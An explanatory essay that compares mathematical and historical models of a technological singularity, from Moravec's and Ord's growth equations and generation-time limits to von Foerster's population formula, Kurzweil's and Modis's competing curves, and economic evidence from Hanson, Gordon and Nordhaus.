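The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1, not just 2, produces a finite-time singularity, although the date gets later as the exponent approaches 1. In the example above, with an exponent of *p*, the singularity is 1/(*p* − 1) years away, which is ten years for *p* = 1.1 and a century for *p* = 1.01.

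This makes the type of growth very hard to identify from early data. Over the first year, the curve for *p* = 1.01 rises only about 0.5% higher than the exponential one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that the exponential trends of its day were fully consistent with a later singularity. But those trends were about equally consistent with *p* = 0.99, which never produces one.

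The exponent combines several effects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's equation, adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionately, because they duplicate one another's work. A number λ, at most 1, measures how much of the benefit remains. A second number, β, measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

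Now suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research workforce grows in step with *A*. The exponent is then *p* = 1 + λ − β, and growth runs away if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, *p* is 1.3. With the values swapped, *p* is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Whether λ is larger than β is an empirical question.

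In this derivation, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls it a model of a "labour explosion". The model may understate what could happen, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Solomonoff's 1985 paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses two linked equations. In the first, the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows with the amount of computing power its budget buys. In the second, computing power per dollar rises at a percentage rate proportional to the size of that community. If the community stayed the same size, the cost of computing would halve every four years. The paper doesn't contain the series of shrinking doubling times for computing (two years, one year, six months and so on) that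 Ord and others credit to it.

Together, the equations make the community's growth rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, which is the *p* = 2 case. Solomonoff calculates that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if one year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, so cutting spending by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long.

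Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because he wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. His model depended on computing becoming exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that expecting more such technologies rested only on faith in past performance. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

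In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) formalised Vinge's idea with a similar model, which assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. While a constant number of people do the research, knowledge grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and speed becomes infinite on a fixed date.

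In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. The approach to infinity is then easy to miss. Suppose human researchers alone would double computer speed every two years. About 14 years before the singularity, speed would rise 2.75-fold over the next three years or so, compared with 2.72-fold under ordinary exponential growth.

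Moravec called his own assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He also tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, the singularity remains, but if it rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. The singularity therefore requires computing power to rise more than proportionally with knowledge, but not as steeply as he first assumed.

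### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Under the law *kA*ᵖ, all super-exponential growth (growth whose percentage rate keeps rising) reaches infinity on some date. Ord shows that this does not hold for every formula. His test adds up the time that each small gain in *A* takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level. If the total time for all gains up to infinity is finite, there is a singularity. For *p* = 2, the total is one year. If the speed is instead proportional to *A* log *A*, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity even though growth is still super-exponential.

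Moravec found such cases in 2003. In one of them, capability *A* grows at the rate *A*(1 + log *A*), which allows growth to begin at *A* = 1. Capability is then 5.6 after one year, 595 after two, about 194 million after three and about 10⁶⁴ after five, but it is always finite. Squaring the bracketed factor makes capability infinite after exactly one year.

Growth of this sort could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes a similar suggestion that Kurzweil made in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. He argued that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value grows with the number of users multiplied by the logarithm of that number. Ord finds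 this form plausible but concedes that the range of such formulas is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas became even a little harder to find.

### How short can a cycle get?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in capability immediately sped up the search for the next. Real AI development happens in steps, because a company has to design and train a model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. His main result is that a true singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

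If gains under the *p* = 2 law arrive once a year, each year's increase is the square of capability at the start of the year. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. In the continuous version, it became infinite after one year. In the yearly version, it is always finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large.

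Infinitely many cycles of growth can fit into a finite time if the cycles get shorter quickly enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand cycles take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many cycles are complete by any given date. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles take two years in total.

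Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this stepped model if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over endless cycles. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The gains can shrink from one cycle to the next, provided that their sum is unlimited.

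Two of his examples show that a singularity may have little to do with speed in practice, and that a process without one can be far more worrying over the next decade. In the first, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. This process has no singularity, yet if *A* starts at 1, it reaches a 620-digit number after four cycles, or 25 months. In the second, the *n*th cycle takes 1 year divided by *n* to the power 1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This process has a singularity, but it is about a century away, and *A* gains only about two points in the first four cycles.

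The familiar series of computing doublings meets the Zeno condition because its doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to 4 years. The table below compares it with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doublings | Speed (start = 1) | No minimum: year reached | Three-month minimum: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
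| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The minimum generation time makes no difference until the fifth doubling. After that, growth is exponential, with four doublings, or a factor of 16, each year. At the end of year 4, when computers would have become infinitely fast without the minimum, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are a million times as fast before the end of year 8, so a limit on the generation time can rule out a singularity and still allow very fast growth.

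Ord thinks some such limit is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while developing a better method for training a model could take months. An AI system could redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, within seconds. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon stop producing improvements unless the slower parts changed too.

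For this reason Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Growth figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a singularity is coming. Suppose a measure of capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. If this pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite, however many years passed. Ord would still count more-than-proportional returns as evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, because returns over a finite stretch don't determine what happens beyond it.

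### What is *A* measuring?

The results also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Ord points out that neither description is more correct, so calling progress linear or exponential means little without a reason to prefer one scale.

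A singularity depends less on the choice of scale than super-exponential growth does. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But if a quantity grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially, so the growth is no longer super-exponential on a logarithmic scale.

But some scales have a maximum and others do not. The score of Hutter's chess program, for example, could approach 1 or infinity depending on the formula. Ord applies the same point to reliability. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks and improves by one percentage point a year. It averages one failure in every 10 tasks at first, one in 20 after five years and one in 100 after nine. After ten years it never fails, so the average number of tasks per failure is infinite. The graph of that average looks like the *p* = 2 curve, even though the success rate has only risen steadily to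 100%.

Physicists distinguish singularities that a change of coordinates can remove from those that no change can remove. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his coordinates. The infinite average in the reliability example is also of the harmless, removable kind.

Ord's argument is mainly about the time horizon, a widely quoted measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon could in principle become infinite if a system did every task of the tested kinds perfectly, however long. Those tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer, so a system with an infinite horizon might still be poor at learning from experience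 or at original thinking. Another system might also do the same work with far less computing power. A steeply rising time horizon shows progress on the tested tasks, but it is weak evidence that intelligence in general is heading for a singularity.

### From human speed to a plateau

If the generation time has a minimum and capability has a ceiling, an explosion would go through several phases. Ord describes four, which he numbers from zero:

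0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
2. The generation time stops falling. Research is fully automated and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens.

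The table of doublings shows the first three phases. Growth starts at one doubling every two years, accelerates for almost four years, and then continues at four doublings a year. If the ceiling were about a million times the starting level, the fast exponential phase would last roughly four years. The last two phases together form an S-curve. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from limits on training data to limits on intelligence itself, and the lower ones might stop an explosion well short of the best possible mind.

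The sequence assumes that each cycle raises capability by a constant percentage, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Ord considers this plausible but doesn't show that it is true. If the gains shrank from one cycle to the next, phase 2 would be slower than exponential, and phase 1 might hardly be noticeable.

### Why modellers don't expect infinity

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" in his 2009 survey. One was infinite progress in a finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. Ord is unsure whether anyone working on these models believes that capability will really become infinite.

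Kurzweil himself doubted that growth could become infinite. Ord quotes him as saying in the 2003 exchange that it was hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In his own model of accelerating progress, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg points out that this is only because Kurzweil assumes the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, as it presumably would by enriching the economy, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

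Some economists reject growth models that produce infinite knowledge in finite time, which they argue is impossible, and choose equations that exclude it. Sandberg objects that an abstract model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and physicists treat them as limits of the theory but still use it elsewhere. A growth model with a singularity might describe the next twenty years well, then fail when something it leaves out becomes important.

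That defence is reasonable, but it means that the date when the model reaches infinity is only a date before which the equation must fail, not a forecast of any particular event. The equation has to be tested on whether it fits better than a plain exponential over the period when it is supposed to apply.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. He told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI advances mainly through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or through rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce.

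## Does the history of technology point to a runaway or a levelling off?

Small changes in a growth model's assumptions can determine whether it produces a singularity or a plateau, so several writers have turned to the historical record to choose between the two. Kurzweil sees one long acceleration that will continue through this century. Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs the forecasting consultancy Growth Dynamics, uses some of the same data but concludes that growth is about to slow. The record does support a very long acceleration, but it is a much weaker guide to what comes next. Both men's forecasts for specific dates have had mixed results, and the early part of a growth curve gives almost no information about where the curve will end.

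### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that evolution, whether of species or of machines, is a feedback loop. It uses the methods it already has to produce the next ones, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the last. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. People also spend more on developing a technology as it gives more for the money, which adds a second feedback loop. Kurzweil therefore expects "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

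The usual objection to a runaway is that growth eventually hits a limit, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil accepts that this is true of any single technology, which follows an S-curve and flattens as it exhausts its potential. But he argues that engineers then move to another method, and growth continues. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than those before it, which add up to steady exponential growth.

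Kurzweil's strongest example is computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. The computing power $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thought computing was a couple of centuries from its physical limits.

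Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. If that continued, the twenty-first century would contain roughly 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He puts the figure at about 20,000 because he expects the doubling time to shrink.

The doubling time of computing capacity continued to shrink for a while. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so the doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. But the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines also predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, close to his estimate for a human brain. According to the same essay, his own later data fall short of that prediction by two orders of magnitude.

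Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since he assumed a type of calculation that he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Taken at face value, the data imply a doubling about every 18 months since 2000, whereas the formula required one every year. That is still very fast exponential growth, but it fits the cascade of S-curves rather than the double exponential.

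Kurzweil's 2005 book describes many technologies as approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth suddenly turns steep. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that an exponential curve has no knee, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has made the same complaint. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, it seems to take off around year seven on a ten-year graph but around year seventeen on a twenty-year graph, where year seven is in the flat part. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line.

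The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken Kurzweil's law, because he had already written in 2001 that his curve has no mathematical break and that growth stays finite. He wrote that the rupture exists from the limited perspective of the people living through it.

### Do the milestones crowd together, or only the memories of them?

Kurzweil extends the law far beyond computing. The first steps of life took billions of years, but the main animal body plans appeared within tens of millions. Early technologies such as sharp edges and fire took tens of thousands of years, while by AD 1000 a major shift needed only a century or two. His "Countdown to Singularity" graph plots how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line falling towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its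 Big History Implications* compares this with a graph by the Russian researcher Panov, which is the mirror image of Kurzweil's because it plots the number of shifts per year instead of the gaps between them.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered by plotting milestones from 15 independent lists, and these also fell along a straight line. This partly answers the objection, since 15 compilers are unlikely to share his bias.

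It does not answer another criticism, from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who pointed out that a graph of this type leads to "now" whenever somebody draws it. Suppose a chronicler chooses events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before her own time. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and on logarithmic axes they form a straight line. A chronicler in 1600 who chose events at the same distances would get the same line and conclude that history was culminating then.

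Chroniclers tend to choose in roughly this way, because people remember more of the recent past. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has warned that the whole acceleration in such graphs could be an illusion of memory. Using 15 lists does not rule this out if their compilers all lived at the same time.

The lists are also less independent than they look. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, says that four figures in Kurzweil's book present the data behind 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from 13 sources in 2002. For a later version, described in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The new material was 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and one or two suggestions from each of four scientists who had already seen the list.

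Modis once raised the memory problem himself. Somebody had told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He now thinks a handful of major events would still be remembered. That is plausible for fire and writing, but harder to judge for anything from the last fifty years, such as social media, which is on his latest list.

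### The population equation that ends in November 2026

Records of population avoid the problem of choosing events, and they do show a long acceleration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* for the number of people alive in year *t*:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

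The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until 2026.87. On that date, Friday 13 November 2026, the formula gives an infinite population. As of early October 2026, the date is about five weeks away.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and make easier prey. The resulting S-curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in a dish. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger human population may therefore be better at staying alive and may grow faster. In the notation of the previous section, their growth law has an exponent of about 2, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time remaining before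 the formula reaches infinity.

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The typical error was about 7%, across a hundred generations that included several technological revolutions. The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, so the equation could not reliably pick out a particular day such as Friday the 13th. The equation also fails when extended into the past, since it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

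Alexander (2019) attributes the fit to a feedback loop in which more people produce more inventions and better technology supports more people. Growth reinforced itself as long as both links held. The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with rounded population estimates of the kind the United Nations publishes.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
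| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For decades, world population was ahead of the forecast. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the doomsday it predicted.

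Yet *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* dates the end of this kind of growth to the mid-1960s, about thirty years earlier. The two dates are compatible because the earlier one concerns the growth rate and the later one the total. Under the equation, the annual growth rate should have kept climbing, to about 3% by 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. The total stayed above the equation's prediction for some time only because it had started above it.

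Population stopped following the curve because people in richer and better-educated societies chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more births. The 1960 paper had sought a similar fall in births through a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the average family at slightly more than two children. The equation had fitted two thousand years of data, but it failed within about a decade of publication, and nothing in the data had indicated that it would.

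Alexander also concludes that AI might restart the old loop, with machines in the place of people. The Industrial Revolution partly made up for slower population growth with machinery, but it could not turn wealth directly into more researchers. AI might do that, because a company can buy computers far faster than a society can raise and educate scientists. The failure of the equation therefore doesn't rule out a singularity, but it shows that a forecast depends more on the mechanism behind the curve than on how well the curve has fitted so far.

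According to *1960*, an Egyptian, Roman or medieval economist with modern methods could have projected economic growth forward and found that it reached infinity in the early twenty-first century. The population trend, at least, would have given a much less precise date. The 1960 doomsday paper calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

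The historian Henry Adams forecast runaway progress long before computers. Fisher and Severini describe how he worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest.

### Modis's S-curves and their ceilings

Modis thinks all natural growth behaves like the fruit flies. He says anything that grows under competition follows a logistic curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth left before the ceiling. Growth is therefore fastest at the halfway point. He applies this to species, epidemics, rumours and sales of new products, and so to every trend Kurzweil relies on.

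The ceiling is hard to find in advance. The table shows three processes that start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate. Two are logistic, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000, and one is exponential.

| Time | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.05 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 129 | 146 | 148 |
| 7 | 523 | 988 | 1,097 |
| 9 | 890 | 4,476 | 8,103 |
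| 12 | 994 | 9,421 | 162,755 |

At time 3 each process has grown about twentyfold, and the lowest curve is only 2% below the highest. Real data are rarely that accurate. With the 7% scatter in the population estimates, an observer at time 3 could not tell whether growth would stop after another 50-fold rise, after another 500-fold rise, or never. By time 7 the difference is obvious, but by then the first process is past its halfway point.

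The table follows a simple rule. When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 1% of the ceiling the gap is about 1%, at 13% it is 15%, and at 50% the exponential is twice as high. Modis judges that most people could no longer confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15%. A trend that still looks exponential therefore has at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it, if it has a ceiling.

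He also argues for an upper bound on how much growth remains after a trend's "knee". Growth that has reached less than 10% of its final potential cannot seriously affect society, he says. In his three examples (American oil production, transistors per chip and world population), he places the knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. From the lowest figure he concludes that a trend at its knee can rise at most 14-fold, which would be too little for a singularity.

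The transistor example is circular, because Modis fitted a curve that he had already required to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He relied on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations, which would allow at most an eightfold rise. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, admittedly a different type of chip, had 80 billion ten years later.

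American oil production peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the years that followed, so its S-curve seemed almost complete. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 annual production had passed its 1970 peak.

His estimates for the internet were also too low. He thought use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He added that poorer countries would eventually go much further once they had the infrastructure. Today more than 90% of Americans and about two-thirds of all people are online.

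His approach has done better with world population. His fitted curve reaches 9.0 billion in 2040, close to the US Census Bureau's forecast of 9.17 billion. But demographers can observe birth rates, which gives them good reasons, independent of the curve, to expect a levelling off. An S-curve seems most trustworthy when someone can identify what limits the growth.

### Can a series of S-curves keep rising?

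Shale oil is an example of the pattern Kurzweil describes, where a new method starts a second S-curve just as the first one flattens. Modis replies that small S-curves combine into larger "envelope" S-curves, which also flatten.

When successive technologies each follow an S-curve, the long-run trend depends on how their ceilings compare. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and adds its contribution to those of its predecessors. If the ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the total rises about tenfold each decade, and the long-run trend is exponential with small waves in it. If every ceiling is 10, the total rises by 10 each decade, which is linear growth. If the ceilings are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the total never passes 20. The S-curves have the same shape in all three cases, so we cannot infer the long-run trend from their existence alone.

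Modis expects later technologies to offer less than earlier ones, and Kurzweil expects them to offer more. Modis gives no general reason why they should offer less before physical limits apply. Kurzweil's evidence is that computing had changed methods at least four times by 2001 without slowing down. Four successes make a fifth more plausible but do not guarantee it, and computing may be unusual, since Kurzweil chose it because it shows the pattern so well.

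### Counting missing milestones

Modis has also tried to measure the overall pace of change. He assumes that his main milestones are equally important, and defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

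In his 2024 paper, Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his 28 milestones, which run from the Big Bang to the internet. The two curves described the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. The exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Modis counted no new milestones by 2021 and concluded that the logistic forecast was holding.

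In his 2025 paper he changed the count, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years before the logistic forecast and fourteen years after the exponential one. The exponential forecast still does worse, since it predicted several milestones by now instead of one. But the logistic forecast's error is almost as large, and the result depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone who included the smartphone and CRISPR gene editing would reach a different total.

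The latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), uses 14 human milestones, starting with the taming of fire. The six most recent are as follows.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, planes | 1903 | 46 |
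| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | about 27 (forecast) |

Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the complexity values and finds that society is at the peak. He expects the next milestone around 2050, perhaps in bioengineering or quantum computing, and ever longer gaps after that. But no gap in the table is longer than the one before it. The decline appears only in his forecast, because nobody can calculate how much complexity AI has added until the next milestone arrives. He says the trend was purely exponential up to the Renaissance, so the evidence for a bend comes from the few milestones since then, which a curve with three adjustable constants can fit fairly easily.

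Modis supports the curve with an analogy from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the cup is simple to describe at the start, when the two are separate, and at the end, when they are uniform. It is most complex in between, while the cream is still swirling. If societies behave the same way, their complexity must eventually fall. But the analogy doesn't show when, and Modis also applies it to the solar system, where the peak lasts for a very long time on any human scale. A cup of coffee is also roughly a closed system, while the Earth receives constant energy from the Sun. Modis calls his milestone method only a heuristic, which seems fair.

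He also suggests a link between population and the pace of change. World population growth, in people added per year, peaked in 1997 on his fitted curve, and the complexity curve follows about 25 years later, roughly the time a child needs to grow up and start contributing. He says this does not prove a causal link. If there is one, slower population growth should mean slower innovation, much as Alexander supposes, unless machines take over inventing.

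Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist, reached a similar conclusion in 2005 by counting far more events. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per person peaked in the early twentieth century.

Innovation per person can fall while total innovation rises. World population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so the number of innovations a year could have tripled while Huebner's measure fell. The total better reflects how innovation affects society as a whole, because a new vaccine does not become less useful when more people are alive to use it. The rate per person is more relevant to research productivity, or how much each inventor achieves, but economists have better data on that than lists of inventions.

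Huebner's data may also have the opposite bias to Kurzweil's. A historian may leave out recent work whose importance is not yet clear, while someone listing the great turning points of history is inclined to include recent events. This is partly why Huebner's data show decline and Kurzweil's show acceleration. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on fees, the law and how many patents companies file to keep out rivals.

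### The economic record

Measures of economic output depend less on opinions about what was important. Robin Hanson, who criticised Chalmers's argument, divides economic history into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years after farming began. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has doubled about every 15 years.

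In Hanson's view, economic growth keeps a fairly constant rate except for rare jumps. The move to farming made growth almost 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. After another 60-fold jump, the economy would double every three months, and after another 280-fold jump, in less than three weeks. Hanson argues that superhuman intelligence could cause a jump of this size, with the economy doubling at least every quarter and possibly every week.

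Two jumps are a very small sample, and the figures for prehistory are really estimates of population. Hanson's argument shows that a large acceleration would have precedents, which is more than most sceptics allow, but not that another is due. His scheme also does not require growth to become infinite, because growth within each period is ordinary exponential growth.

The American economist Robert Gordon finds a slowdown in recent decades. Measured economic growth fell around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, and he sees no sign in the data of the singularity that Good imagined. Modis similarly argued in 2012 that American output had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve, which fitted the figures better than an exponential curve did.

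Gordon's evidence is strong against Kurzweil's claim that everything accelerates continuously, because computers became vastly cheaper over the same decades and the economy as a whole did not speed up. The evidence is weaker against Good, whose intelligence explosion begins only when machines can do the research themselves. Similarly, in Hanson's scheme, an observer in 1700 would have seen little sign of the industrial growth to come. Slower growth also does not imply a ceiling, since an economy that grows by 2% a year instead of 4% still doubles every 35 years.

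In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asks what the statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching. He argues that this depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If software can replace workers, buildings and materials, ever cheaper computing takes over more and more of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of computing. If it can't, the slow-growing sectors limit overall growth. A restaurant with free computing still needs cooks and food, which soon make up almost all its costs.

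If a singularity is approaching, consumers should spend a rising share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheaper. Capital's share of national income should rise towards 100% as machines do more of the work, and productivity should grow faster each decade. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen, as predicted, but slowly. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and most of his other tests were also negative. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they describe an economy in which computers mostly helped people to work and seldom replaced them in research.

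## Do discoveries get harder faster than machines get better at making them?

Research tends to get harder as it goes on, because people make the easiest discoveries first. A machine that improves itself therefore has to get better faster than the next improvement gets harder. Economists have documented the rising difficulty in several fields. This doesn't refute the singularity by itself, because the outcome depends on how the two rates compare, though sceptics often treat it as a refutation. Published estimates for AI software disagree about which rate is higher.

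### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's date of 2045 in an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. They said programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. They argued that a detailed understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, because scientists had only begun to learn how the brain works.

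Allen and Greaves expected a slowdown instead. In the central passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it applied strongly to the brain, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors.

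Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He also argued that the brain cannot be as intricate as Allen implied, because the genome that guides its growth holds far too little information to specify every connection separately. This is a fair point about the genome's size, but even a short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher.

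AI companies instead made most of their progress by training large networks on data, with little help from neuroscience. The brake on brain research therefore did not hold AI back in the way Allen expected. This doesn't refute his general claim, because AI research could have a complexity brake of its own.

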